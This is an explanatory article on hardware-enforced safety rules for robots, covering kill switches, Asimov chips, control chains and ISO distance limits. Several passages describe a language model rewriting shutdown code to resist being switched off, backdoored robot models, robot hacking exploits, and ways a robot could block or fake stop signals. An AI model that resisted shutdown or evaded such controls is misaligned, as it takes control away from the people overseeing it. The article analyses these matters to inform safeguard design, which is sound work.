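# Hardware-enforced safety rules in robots

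## How a robot's decisions reach its motors, and who might remove its safety rules

A hardware-enforced safety rule is a limit on a robot's behaviour that the robot's own software cannot lift, because the rule, or the part that enforces it, is in a physical component that the software cannot change. The limit can be as simple as a top speed for one joint or as broad as "do not injure a human being". Factories have long fitted industrial robots with circuits that stop the motors when a machine breaks a simple limit. Some engineers and writers now propose going further by storing the rules themselves in memory that nobody can rewrite.

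The worry behind these proposals is that people could change a robot's behavior through its software. A current robot may run on neural networks, take updates over the internet and act on spoken requests, and each of these gives somebody a way to do so. Whether a physical part could withstand such changes depends on the steps between a request and the robot's movement, and on who wants to remove the safety rule.

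### From a request to a moving joint

When a person tells a household robot to put the cup on the table, the words go to the main controller, the computer that plans and commands the robot's motion, including any AI model. (It may be several computers, and some of the work may happen on a distant server.) In Google DeepMind's robotics system of July 2026, two AI models handle a request in turn. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes the first as a planner that observes the room, works out the steps, passes them on and tracks progress until the task is done. Its output is text, according to the model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026), so for the cup it might produce "pick up the cup" and then "set it down on the table". The second, called a vision-language-action model (here, "action model"), turns those words and camera images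 into movement.

The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) writes an action model as π(Aₜ | oₜ), the probability of each possible sequence of actions Aₜ given the robot's observation oₜ at time t. The observation consists of camera images, the instruction, and readings from the robot's joints. Aₜ covers only a short period, after which the robot observes again and the model produces the next sequence. The formula has no term for a safety rule. A model can learn in training to keep clear of people, but that behaviour is stored in the same learned numbers as everything else it has learned, so anyone who replaces those numbers also replaces the safety behaviour.

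The layers closer to the motors run faster. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes three layers in one humanoid. A slow layer interprets the scene and the language. A second layer sets target positions for every joint 200 times a second, and a third turns those targets into motor commands 1,000 times a second while keeping the robot balanced. The third layer is itself a neural network with ten million parameters, and it replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. Engineers can read and check a speed limit written in code, but they can't find such a line among learned parameters, so a limit that people can inspect has to be outside the network.

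The commands end at the motor drives, the electronics that switch current through each motor's windings. More current gives more turning force. The motor is an actuator, the general word for a part that turns a command into movement. A drive usually runs its own firmware, which is low-level software stored in a device's chips. By this stage, the signal to the elbow's drive is a set of numbers, and nothing in it refers to a cup, a table or a person. When the elbow turns, a sensor reads the new angle, and the reading travels back to the action model as part of the next observation.

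Software can change at almost any of these links, often for good reasons. Parada reports that Google DeepMind's on-device action model can adapt to a new two-armed robot within a few hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu) describes a planner that can pass its steps to any action model the user chooses. Unwelcome changes come in through the same links. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides a robot into four layers, from cloud services at the top to sensors and motors at the bottom, and describes ways to break into each.

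A separate checker is a device that checks each planned action against safety rules before the command reaches the motors. A safety controller is a separate computer or circuit that monitors whether the robot stays within limits, such as a maximum joint speed, and can stop the robot regardless of what the main controller commands.

| Link in the chain | What it passes on for the cup | How someone could change it | What could sit there as a safeguard |
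|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Steps in words | A misleading instruction, or a different model on the server | A second model that reads the plan and can refuse it |
| Action model | A short run of movements | Tampered training data, or a false update | A separate checker on the model's output |
| Motion control | Joint targets, then motor commands | A rogue program that joins the robot's internal network and sends its own commands | A safety controller that measures the actual motion |
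| Motor drive | Current to the elbow motor | New firmware, or altered limits entered through a maintenance port | Fixed limits on speed, force or current |
| Power supply | Energy for the drive | Rewiring | A switch that opens when a condition fails |

Makers already recommend safeguards at more than one of these places. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On Device Model Card* advises users to connect the action model to a reasoning model that assesses whether a task is dangerous, and to hardware-specific low-level controllers that prevent collisions and regulate force. The low-level controllers work with distances and forces, so only the reasoning model can identify that the cup holds boiling water.

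*From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, 2026) traces threats through a design in which a server consults a language model in the cloud and then sends commands by radio to a wheeled or tracked robot. The paper treats the language model as untrusted, so it never assumes that the model's plans are safe or correct. It identifies six points where data crosses from a less trusted zone into a more trusted one. One of the attack routes it describes runs from the user's request to the motors without any independent check on what the request meant.

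### Safety and security

Engineers use "safety" for protection from faults and accidents, and "security" for protection from deliberate interference. The results of an accident and an attack can look identical. Feng and colleagues describe a laser distance sensor that reports an obstacle where there is none. An unlucky reflection or a laser aimed at the sensor can cause this error, and in both cases the robot may brake hard unnecessarily.

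Protecting a robot against deliberate tampering takes different engineering from protecting it against faults, because the odds of failure are different. Suppose two circuits monitor the speed of the robot's elbow, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in any given hour. If the failures are independent, the chance that both circuits fail in the same hour is 1 in 100 million, and a designer concerned with faults might reasonably decide that two circuits are enough. Now suppose somebody wants the elbow to move too fast and learns how to falsify one circuit's reading. If the second circuit is a copy of the first, the same trick works on it. Multiplying the two probabilities is therefore a sound way to estimate the risk from wear and loose wires, but not the risk from deliberate tampering.

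Shah (2019), in *Security Landscape for Robotics*, argued that once a robot joins a network, its safety problems become security problems, and described cases where protections against error failed against deliberate attacks. In one, Alemzadeh and colleagues attacked a surgical robot by exploiting the delay between software checking a command and the robot carrying it out. Because of this delay, a check can work correctly and still examine a command that the arm never receives. In another, Quarta and colleagues altered an industrial robot's calibration values, which its controller uses to correct for known sensor errors. The controller then corrected for errors that the sensors did not have, and a motor moved erratically.

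A stop function can have the same weakness. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60*, an advisory from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, reports that anyone on this robot dog's internal Wi-Fi could steer it or trigger its emergency stop without logging in. Letting anyone stop a dangerous machine is good safety practice as long as nobody nearby intends harm. INCIBE reported no fix.

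### Five threats to a safety rule

The first threat is chance faults, which happen without anyone intending harm. Feng and colleagues list wear, wiring faults, power loss and heat among the causes of failure in brakes, grippers and joint locks, and add that a motor can become unstable when its controller misses a deadline. In the robot with the cup, a late command could keep the elbow moving a few milliseconds too long, so that the cup hits the table's edge. A fault can also damage the safety rule itself. Computers store numbers as bits, each worth a power of two, and if the bit worth 512 flips from 0 to 1, a speed limit of 250 millimetres per second becomes 762.

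A remote intruder gets in through the robot's connections. In August 2026 the security researcher Olivier Laflamme disclosed two ways to take full control of the computer that runs the movement of the Unitree G1 EDU, a humanoid robot. According to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), one of them began within Bluetooth range, without pairing, and relied on a cloud service that gave out a robot's key material without checking who owned the robot. Unitree had closed that gap in July. A firmware version from September reportedly blocks the rest of the route, though Laflamme has not tested it, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026). An intruder with full control of the computer could have edited any ordinary file on it, including one that stored a safety rule.

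Modern Robotics & A.I. also reports on a new public database of flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. Of 1,134 assessed records, 897 (79%) describe a flaw that an attacker can use over a network or from nearby, and only eight describe one that requires touching the hardware. The low count doesn't show that physical tampering is a minor threat, because the database counts disclosed flaws, and someone who can open up a robot often doesn't need a flaw to tamper with it.

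An owner, a repairer or a thief can work on a robot for as long as they like. In *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells*, Laflamme (2026) describes how he and a fellow researcher bought a Unitree robot dog and, after seven days, could run their own code on it with full rights by pressing a button on the handheld controller. Someone with physical access can also attack a robot without changing its software. Nagaraja and colleagues consider an attacker who inserts a device between the camera and the computer, so that sound software receives false images. Access to one machine can also put others at risk. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that a researcher took a digital certificate from one Shark robot vacuum and used it to command a second. He owned both, but the certificate's permissions extended to other customers' machines in the same cloud region until the maker fixed the flaw in July 2026.

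The robot's own AI would not have to break in to remove the safety rules, because it already runs on the main controller or sends it instructions. In Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a language model steered a robot dog on patrol in a room with a large red shutdown button. In 3 of 10 physical trials and 52 of 100 simulated ones, the model acted to prevent the shutdown after it saw a person press the button, for instance by changing the code that handled shutdown.

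Researchers disagree about why the model resisted shutdown. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined an earlier, software-only Palisade test and attributed the resistance to a misguided effort to finish the assigned task. The resistance vanished when the instructions plainly gave shutdown priority. In Palisade's simulated robot trials, explicit instructions to allow shutdown reduced the resistance but did not end it. The explanation matters a good deal for training a model but less for deciding where to keep a safety rule, because under either account the model could reach the shutdown code and sometimes rewrote it.

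The last person who might remove the safety rules is a builder who never wanted them. Hidden sabotage of an AI model is a partial example. DeGeurin (2026) reports in *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* that computer scientists planted a secret backdoor in a model, so that a single code word could set off the dangerous behaviour. Whoever trains a robot's model could do the same, and a buyer who never spoke the word might notice nothing wrong. Nagaraja and colleagues do not analyse tampering with training data or the model's supply chain, because their design relies on an outside provider's language model, whose training they do not control. A builder who wants a dangerous robot for personal use does not need to hide anything. They choose the motors, drives and software, and can leave out the safety controller and its rules.

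## Proposals to build safety rules into a robot's hardware

The idea of a robot that cannot break its safety rules comes from fiction. Isaac Asimov first set out all three of his Laws of Robotics in the short story "Runaround" in March 1942, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Laws of Robotics*. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm. The Second Law requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First, and the Third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two. Asimov's engineers build the laws into the circuits of each robot's "positronic brain", so the robot physically cannot break them.

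Roger Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, treated Asimov's robot stories as a design and worked out what an engineer would need to build it. One character claims that a robot would stop working long before enough could go wrong to alter its First Law. For that to be true, Clarke argued, the robot would need an extra controller that detects any possible departure from the laws and either reports it or immobilises the robot. Writing the laws permanently into the brain would not be enough, because a damaged brain might keep moving the arms after it stopped applying the laws.

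Clarke also collected cases in which robots obey their laws but people still come to harm. In one story, officials obtain robots without the "through inaction" half of the First Law, so that they will stop pulling workers out of mild radiation. Such a robot could drop a heavy weight above a person, knowing it could catch the weight in time, and the law would then allow it not to catch the weight. In another story, someone tells one robot to add a chemical to a glass of milk and a second robot to serve it, and neither knows it is helping to poison anyone. A maker could also narrow a robot's definition of "human being" without changing the law's wording. Checking the wording would not reveal a problem in either of the last two cases.

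Clarke concluded that no set of rules can reliably constrain robots. But Asimov needed laws that failed, because the failures gave him his plots. His stories therefore show many ways broad laws can go wrong, but they are weak evidence about a narrow rule such as a speed limit. *An Asimov Box for Safeguarding Robots* (2026), a set of slides from Princeton University's Keller Center that proposes a separate checker, reports "few if any efforts" to build the laws themselves.

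### Three sketches for real robots

Louis Del Monte, a physicist who led microelectronics work at IBM and Honeywell, proposed "Asimov chips" in a 2014 book. He explained them in interviews with Emerj and with Faggella (*Hard-Wired AI*, 2015). Don Wilkins described a "kill box" in a half-joking essay, *Eliminating an Unfriendly AI* (2015). *Safeguarding Humanity*, a post by K G Lakmal Deshapriya on the forum LessWrong, suggests controlling a robot's processor through a one-time programmable chip. All three proposals are sketches, without prototypes or test results.

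| | Del Monte's Asimov chip | Wilkins's kill box | Deshapriya's chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the rule is | In solid-state circuits | In a box inside the robot that only an outside source can reprogram | In people's heads; the chip holds only the off switch |
| What the device senses | The action the machine is about to take | Every command and sensor reading, plus location and tampering | A stop order from the maker or owner |
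| What it does on a violation | Blocks the action | Erases the AI | Cuts power to the main processor |
| Main threat | An AI with aims of its own | An AI with aims of its own, perhaps with a human helper | An AI that escapes human control |

### A filter that blocks harmful actions

Del Monte's concern began with a 2009 Swiss experiment in which robots searched for food and lit a lamp to tell the others when they found it. The researchers copied the programs of the most successful robots into the next generation. After about 50 generations some robots had stopped cooperating, and by the 200th none lit its lamp. Del Monte saw this as the beginnings of self-preservation. A simpler explanation is that robots that lit the lamp attracted rivals, which pushed them away from the food, so they scored fewer points and the researchers copied their programs less often. Either way, training removed a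 behaviour the designers wanted, which is a reason to put a safety rule where training cannot change it.

The Asimov chip would sit inside the robot and filter its actions. It would run each intended action through a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions, to determine whether the action would harm a human. In Del Monte's example, the chip would prevent the robot from crushing a person's hand during a handshake. A fixed limit on grip force could do this without having to identify the hand, but the same limit would apply when the robot opened a tight jar. To allow more force on the jar, the chip would have to distinguish it from a hand.

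Del Monte accepts that the chip would sometimes be wrong but gives no error rate. The rate would have to be very low. A filter that checked 1,000 motor commands a second, the pace at which Figure's humanoid issues them, and misjudged one in a million would make a mistake about every 17 minutes.

A filter also enforces only half of the First Law, because it can block commands but cannot issue them. If the robot stands still while a child walks into the road, the filter has nothing to block. It could even prevent a rescue. Clarke recalls that in Asimov's first robot story, the robot Robbie snatches a girl out of the path of a tractor and knocks the breath out of her. A filter that blocked every movement likely to hurt somebody would have stopped him.

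Culpepper (2015), in *A Reader's Response to "Hard-Wired AI"*, objected that nobody has an adequate definition of ethics to build into a machine. This is a serious problem for a chip that has to recognise harm in general, but much less serious for a limit on grip force. Culpepper also called cutting the power to a superintelligent machine a "vain hope", and compared people who plan to control such a machine to fleas planning to control people. The analogy does not show how the machine would get past a circuit it cannot rewrite. Even if Culpepper is right about superintelligence, a filter could still stop a faulty command or one sent by an ordinary intruder.

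### A box that erases the AI

Wilkins starts from a flaw in Asimov's design, which makes the laws part of the robots' reasoning. The robots eventually conclude that they are the humans and that people are not. Wilkins therefore separates the rules from the reasoning. Every command from the AI, and everything it senses, passes through the kill box, and the AI has no connection that would let it change the box's program.

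The box erases the AI if it moves its limbs in a way that harms or would harm a person, travels beyond a five-mile radius, or tries to download its own programming or gain control of a weapon. Wilkins counts anything sharper than a butter knife as a weapon. Sensors on the box detect anything that touches it and any motion of the box that does not match the motion of the robot's body.

Disobeying a human instruction also triggers erasure of the AI, and Wilkins does not rank the triggers. If somebody tells the robot to hit a bystander, both obeying and refusing erase the AI. Anyone able to give the robot orders could therefore destroy its AI with one such order. Asimov avoided this conflict between rules by ranking obedience below the ban on harm.

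Wilkins puts two boxes in each robot, and each erases the AI if it detects unusual behaviour in the other. This makes it harder to disable one box unnoticed, but it also doubles the opportunities for a mistaken erasure. If each box develops a fault once every 10,000 hours on average, a robot with two would lose its AI about once every 5,000 hours, or roughly every seven months of continuous running.

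Wilkins also does not describe what the limbs do after the program is erased. Deleting a program does not by itself cut the current to a motor, and a drive may keep pushing towards the last position it received.

Besides the kill box, Wilkins gives the robot permissions that expire. The robot receives its power wirelessly and shuts down if it leaves the transmitter's range, and renewing the supply requires a code. At least once every 24 hours, it must also see its owner's face and hear the owner speak a secret phrase, which it compares with a copy in memory that the AI cannot read. Wilkins points out that a clever robot might find car batteries or build an artificial head that says the phrase. Even without such tricks, a robot that becomes dangerous just after a renewal has almost a day before its permission expires.

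### A chip that switches off the processor

Deshapriya proposes a simpler design that uses a one-time programmable chip, which a maker can write only once. The robot's main processor would draw its power through the chip, and the manufacturer or owner could use the chip to turn the processor off. A common rule would require the chip in every robot, including military ones. The chip would not detect violations, so people would have to notice that a robot had crossed a limit and send the order to stop.

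One forum reader replied that the plan "absolutely won't work", for reasons already given on the site. A second reader described the problems in detail, starting with how the order would reach the chip. The chip would need its own antenna, a reserved band of radio frequencies and transmitters covering the whole Earth. The robot's shell would have to let radio waves through, which rules out many metals. A robot could still cover an external antenna with foil. An internal antenna would be harder to reach, but the reader expected that robots would eventually need to repair their own insides.

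The reader then considered the reverse arrangement, in which the robot runs only while it receives a "live" signal. Blocking the signal with foil or attacking the transmitters would then stop the robot, but robots would also stop wherever reception is poor. Robots might also broadcast a false live signal. A digital signature, a value that only the holder of a secret key can produce, would expose the forgery, although the reader noted that somebody could force the holder to give up the key.

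A robot can still evade shutdown when a stop signal is combined with a live signal. In the reader's example, the stop signal uses 42 megahertz and the live signal 44. The robot wraps its antenna in foil to block the stop signal, and a small radio inside the foil imitates the live one. Signatures would defeat the imitation, but the robot could instead receive the genuine live signal outside the foil and repeat it inside. With only a live signal, the robot would have nothing to repeat once the operator stopped transmitting. However, each robot would need its own live signal, or the operator would have to stop all of them to stop one.

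Somebody also has to hold the codes. If a chip company gives them to many people, terrorists or a hostile state have more chances to obtain a copy. If it gives them to only a few, accidents or a skilled deception could leave the company with no working codes. One reader doubted that owners could be trusted with them, since they struggle to keep track of their bank passwords. Institutions can be careless too. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) repeats a report that for 15 years the code that guarded US nuclear missiles against unauthorised launch was 00000000.

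The reader concluded that the chip would make a successful attack a little harder. Deshapriya does not claim complete protection either, and concedes that an AI could take full control if it manufactured separate robots without the chip, but thinks the chip would delay this. Clarke had found the same gap in Asimov's world and proposed a law that no robot may help to design or make a robot that is not subject to the laws. He added that it would have to be illegal for human manufacturers to make one.

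### Proof checkers, watchdogs and public ledgers

Researchers have proposed more elaborate designs, but *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) still lists moving safety from software into hardware as an open question. The most ambitious design, by Tegmark and Omohundro, would put secure hardware in robots, drones and other dangerous machines. The hardware would hold a formal specification, which is a rule in mathematical language, and check actions against it before the machine carries them out. In one version, the AI must supply a mathematical proof that its action satisfies the specification.

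The proposal relies on proofs being quick to check, even though finding one can take an enormous search. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a proof checker that is only 300 lines long. Nobody has to trust the AI that wrote a proof, because the checker rejects false proofs whatever their source. But a proof about a robot applies to a mathematical description of the robot, which may be inaccurate. If the description assumes a firm grip and the cup is wet, the robot can drop the cup even though the proof is correct. Tegmark and Omohundro list the size of such errors among the problems to solve, and say that some of the parts they need do not exist yet.

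*Principles for new ASI Safety Paradigms* (Wittkotter and Yampolskiy, 2021) proposes "watchdog" hardware for all computing devices. A watchdog sits on the data connection between the main processor and a part such as the storage drive, so software on the processor can reach that part only through the watchdog. The main processor can neither read nor change the watchdog's own software, and a comparison with an outside server shows whether that software is intact. A worldwide radio signal, or the absence of a regular all-clear message, could shut down hostile AI on every device. The watchdogs monitor storage, network traffic and the processor, but they do not measure physical movement such as the speed of a robot's arm.

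OpenMind, a robot software company, already has working code. Its chief executive wrote in Fortune (2025) that its robots download "immutable guardrails" when they start up. The rules are on Ethereum, a public ledger shared by many computers, so nobody can quietly edit them. According to OpenMind's *Asimov Governance*, the rules are a version of Asimov's laws, an instruction to be kind, and a minimum distance of 50 centimetres from people unless someone instructs the robot otherwise. The software inserts this text into the prompts of the language models that choose the robot's actions.

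The ledger protects the original rules, but the robot acts on a downloaded copy. An intruder who controls the robot's computer could alter that copy or direct the software to different rules. If the download fails, the loading function returns nothing, and OpenMind's documentation does not describe a circuit that would then keep the robot still. Even with the correct text in the prompt, the 50-centimetre rule works only if the language model follows it.

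None of these designs combines read-only memory, a shielded enclosure, a power lockout and checksums in one robot. Deshapriya's design has the read-only memory and the power lockout but doesn't check that the rest of the system is intact. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy's design has an integrity check and a remote shutdown. Tegmark and Omohundro's design comes closest, with signature checks, shielded devices that detect tampering, and fuses that can disable the hardware.

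### Keeping the safeguard secret

Wilkins also wants to keep the AI from knowing that the kill box exists. The AI cannot sense the box's location or condition, and it is erased if it touches a dummy box or searches for information about the design. A mirror in the robot's room carries an ultraviolet pattern that the robot must see every day without being aware of it.

Cryptographers have long distrusted protection that depends on keeping a design secret. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even when the enemy knows how it works, as long as the key is secret. A leaked kill box design is harder to replace than a leaked key, because every robot with a kill box shares the design and the maker cannot easily change the robots it has already sold.

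Much of the kill box would still work even if an AI knew every detail of its design. The AI would have no connection for reprogramming the box, and its commands would still have to pass through the box. The mirror, the dummies and the hidden location would lose most of their value. The spoken phrase is closer to a key because the owner can change it, but the owner says it aloud every day where anyone could record it.

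The design would probably leak, because a buyer could take a kill box apart, much as Laflamme and a colleague broke into their own robot dog. Opening the box would erase that robot's AI, but the buyer could still study the parts and use what they learned on another robot. Wilkins also published the idea on the open web, where an AI model could learn of it in training, before being installed in a robot.

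Wilkins expects some leaks, since a human sympathiser might tell the AI about the box or the AI might deduce that it exists. He argues that the AI could never be sure it had found every trap, or even that it was in the real world and not a simulation, so its safest course would be to behave well. This argument assumes an AI that wants to survive and is cautious about risks. It does not apply to faults such as a loose wire, or to an intruder who does not care whether the owner loses the robot.

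Wittkotter and Yampolskiy would publish the hardware design of their watchdogs so that many experts could look for malicious changes. They would keep secret which monitoring tools are active at a given moment, and operators could change the selection if the AI discovered it. Outside inspection would matter even more for a kill box, because it reads every sensor, can block any command and accepts new programs from outside. That would make it one of the best places in the robot for a dishonest maker, or a thief with the maker's access, to hide a backdoor.

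## Which rules a circuit can check

A circuit is good at comparing a measurement with a stored number. To enforce a speed limit on a robot's elbow, for example, it can read the joint's angle twice, a thousandth of a second apart. If the elbow turned 0.2 degrees in that time, it is moving at 200 degrees per second, which breaks a limit of 180. The circuit can check this without any information about what the arm is doing or why. Del Monte's decision tree and Wilkins's kill box would both have to determine whether a movement will harm somebody, and neither proposal explains how a circuit could do that.

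No sensor directly measures "harm to a person," so a simple circuit can check a rule only if engineers can restate it as a comparison between sensor readings.

### Limits on the arm itself

Factories already use many rules of this kind. Universal Robots' *Safety Related Functions and Interfaces*, part of the manual for a robot arm, lists ten limits that users can set. Nine cover the angle and speed of each joint, the speed, force, momentum and power of the arm, the tilt of the tool, and the time and distance the arm may take to stop. The tenth keeps the arm within imaginary flat walls called safety planes. If the arm exceeds a limit, the safety system stops it. ABB sells similar functions for its own robots under the name SafeMove. DGUV, the German Social Accident Insurance, lists safe monitoring of force, speed and position among the functions that robots usually need if they work alongside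 people.

Different hazards require different limits. A force limit helps when a slow, strong arm traps a hand against a table, but a speed limit does not. Momentum, which is mass multiplied by speed, matters more in a collision, because a heavy arm hits harder than a light one at the same speed.

Some limits take effect before the arm reaches them. If a user sets the stopping time to 300 milliseconds, the arm stays slow enough to stop within that time, according to Universal Robots' *Robot Limits*. The arm also slows as it approaches a safety plane, so it does not overshoot.

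Universal Robots also sets a limit on each joint's torque (turning force) at the factory, and users cannot change it. This is weaker than write protection, because software may still be able to rewrite a limit that is missing from the user's menus.

The manual also warns that the safety system does not protect the tool on the end of the arm or monitor whether it is working. A gripper could close on a finger while every joint of the arm is still. The system does limit the speed of the tool's centre, but the user has to enter its position. If a joint turns at one radian (about 57 degrees) per second and the user has entered a point 0.8 metres from it, the system calculates a speed of 0.8 metres per second. If someone then fits a tool that reaches 0.4 metres further without updating the position, its tip moves at 1.2 metres per second, but the calculated speed stays at 0.8.

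### How far away a person must be

A robot can also measure the distance to people nearby and slow down or stop when somebody comes too close. The minimum gap is called the protective separation distance. Its formula used to be in a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. It is now in a binding annex of ISO 10218-2:2025, the international standard for industrial robot installations, according to Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, give it as:

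Sp = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

Suppose a person walks towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second while the arm moves towards them at 1 metre per second. The arm takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to stop.

| Term | Meaning | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sh | How far the person moves before the arm has stopped | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 m |
| Sr | How far the arm moves before it starts to brake | 1 × 0.1 | 0.10 m |
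| Ss | How far the arm moves while braking | ½ × 1 × 0.3 | 0.15 m |
| C | How far a body part can enter the sensor's field before the sensor detects it | Assumed | 0.08 m |
| Zd | Uncertainty in the person's measured position | Assumed | 0.02 m |
| Zr | Uncertainty in the robot's measured position | Assumed | 0.02 m |
| Sp | Protective separation distance | Sum | 1.01 m |

The half in the third row comes from assuming that the arm brakes steadily, so its average speed while braking is half its starting speed. The three assumed values come from the experiments in *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026). For a light curtain, a row of beams that detects objects crossing it, *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives C as 8 × (d − 14) millimetres, where d is the size in millimetres of the smallest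 object the curtain can detect. If d is 24 millimetres, C is 80 millimetres.

Almost two thirds of the total comes from the person's own movement, which the robot cannot control. The total assumes a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second. The standard value for a reaching hand is 2 metres per second, which raises the total to 1.17 metres. Someone running at 3 metres per second would cover 1.2 metres before the arm stopped, more than the whole distance in the table. If brake wear doubled the stopping time to 0.6 seconds, the required distance would rise to 1.64 metres.

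Stopping time is harder to determine for humanoids. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* points out that a humanoid's stopping time depends on its balancing software and where it is in its stride, and that nobody has certified a value. The paper's design therefore uses the longest measured stopping time and restricts where and how fast the robot walks.

A controller can also solve the formula for the arm's maximum speed at the current distance. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, did this for a Universal Robots arm, with a reaction time of 0.15 seconds and a minimum gap of 25 centimetres. With these settings, the arm may approach a walking person at about 1.4 metres per second from 2 metres away and at 0.57 metres per second from 1 metre, and it must stop at 49 centimetres.

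This caution slows the robot's work. In a 15,000-second simulation, the arm finished only 41 laps of its task under the conventional rule. With another controller, which used the person's acceleration to predict the smallest gap between them and could make the arm swerve, it finished 994, although it strayed well off its planned path. Factories therefore have a strong reason to want more sophisticated rules, which need more information about the person.

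Ordinary distance sensors cannot tell a person from a delivery vehicle, so a robot slows down for both and stops needlessly for vehicles. Himmelsbach and colleagues proposed allowing smaller distances for vehicles, which requires telling the two apart. Weight alone would not be enough, because a worker carrying a load can put 60 kilograms on one foot, while a light vehicle may put only 50 on one wheel. They tested thermal cameras, which detected people up to four metres away, but clothing and helmets weaken the heat signal. Under the new rule, the robot could therefore mistake a well-covered worker for a vehicle and fail to stop.

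### What the contact limits rest on

Some robots work close enough to people to touch them. ISO/TS 15066 set force and pressure limits for 29 regions of the body. It distinguished clamping, where the body part cannot move away, from impact, where it can. Hartmann and colleagues found that the 2025 standard keeps the same values as guidance and requires the installer to measure contact forces and pressures.

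These limits are based largely on when contact starts to hurt. In a DGUV study completed in 2014, researchers pressed a measuring device against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy people aged 18 to 66, who pressed a button when they felt pain. Pressure values selected from the results went into documents for collaborative robots, according to DGUV's *Human mechanical strain limits (pain thresholds)* (2015).

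The evidence for the impact limits was weaker. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* traces the clamping limits to trials on people but the impact limits to surveys of earlier literature. Researchers who later tested more than 100 people, partly with a pendulum, wrote in a report for DGUV that the existing limits came from a literature survey and that nobody had verified them in experiments on people. The two accounts conflict over clamping, but in both, the original impact limits lack a direct experimental basis.

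A household robot would also meet toddlers, frail people in their eighties and others unlike the subjects of the 2014 study. Hartmann and colleagues note that the 2025 standard for industrial robots excludes service robots that deal with the public and consumer products for the home.

A force sensor in a joint also cannot detect which body part the arm is pressing, so to be safe, the circuit has to apply the lowest limit for any part the arm might touch. Pressure also depends on the contact area. A push of 100 newtons spread over 10 square centimetres gives 10 newtons per square centimetre, but on a blade edge with an area of 0.1 square centimetres it gives 1,000. DGUV's guidance therefore bases the force limit partly on the shape of the robot's edges, but that limit is no longer safe if someone puts a knife in the gripper.

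### What "do not injure a human being" requires

The roboticist George Pappas points out in GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) that pouring hot water into a mug is fine but pouring it onto someone's hand is not. If the hand is where the mug would have been, the arm can make the same movement in both cases, with the same joint angles, speeds and forces, so none of the ten limits in the Universal Robots manual would distinguish them.

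To tell them apart, a robot has to sense the scene, recognise what is in it and predict what will happen next. The table compares what different rules require.

| Rule | What the robot must sense | What it must recognise | What it must predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the elbow below 180 degrees per second | The joint's angle over time | Nothing | Nothing |
| Keep the protective separation distance | Distance and the arm's speed | Nothing, if it stops for any object | Its own stopping distance and the person's approach |
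| Do not pour hot water on anyone | Temperature, and the positions of kettle, mug and hand | The hand, the mug and the water | Where the water will land and whether the hand will move |
| Do not serve spoiled milk | Smell or another sign of decay | Spoilage | That somebody will drink it |
| Do not injure a human being | Anything relevant to any injury | Every person and every hazard | The results of every action |

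*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* points out that a robot without a sense of smell cannot detect that milk has gone off. The robot could check the date on the carton, but milk left out of the fridge can spoil before then. Illness from spoiled milk may also appear hours later, and the robot has no sensor to detect it, whereas a force sensor registers immediately when a gripper squeezes a hand.

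Recognition can fail even when the sensors work. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a driverless taxi that dragged a pedestrian across a San Francisco street. Its software misclassified the situation and began to pull over when it should have stayed still. Pulling over is usually cautious, so a rule requiring caution would not necessarily have helped.

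A factory can often avoid these problems by controlling the surroundings. It could bolt a mug holder to the bench, let the arm tilt the kettle only inside safety planes around the holder, and stop the arm whenever a hand breaks a light curtain. A circuit can check both the tilt rule and the light curtain rule. They prevent burns because an engineer has already decided where the mug will be and kept people away from it, whereas at home a person might be holding the mug.

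### Intact rules and false readings

A rule such as "do not injure a human being", even if stored in memory that nobody can rewrite, affects a robot's movements only after other parts have found the people nearby and predicted what would injure them. In a current robot, those parts are likely to be neural networks, whose learned weights change with updates. If someone retrained the vision network to label crouching people as furniture, the rule would be intact, but the robot would not apply it to those people. In Clarke's example, a maker causes the same problem by narrowing the definition of "human being".

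The maker could also write-protect the networks to stop the retraining, but then it could not correct their mistakes without replacing the memory. For example, the vision network might turn out to miss people in wheelchairs. A speed limit rarely needs such corrections.

Numerical rules have a smaller version of the same weakness, because somebody can alter the calibration values, as Quarta and colleagues did. If 100 pulses from the elbow's sensor equal one degree of rotation and an intruder changes the stored value to 200, the circuit measures half the elbow's true speed, and a limit of 180 degrees per second lets it turn at 360. But the calibration value is a single number, so a maker can easily protect it together with the limit.

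An attacker can give a robot false readings even if all its stored data is intact. If the scanner of the robot that needs 1.01 metres to stop safely is made to report everyone as half a metre further away than they are, the robot starts to stop when the person is really 51 centimetres away. The person and the arm together cover 89 centimetres before the robot comes to rest, so they collide. The allowance for sensor uncertainty does not prevent this, because it covers only ordinary errors of two centimetres.

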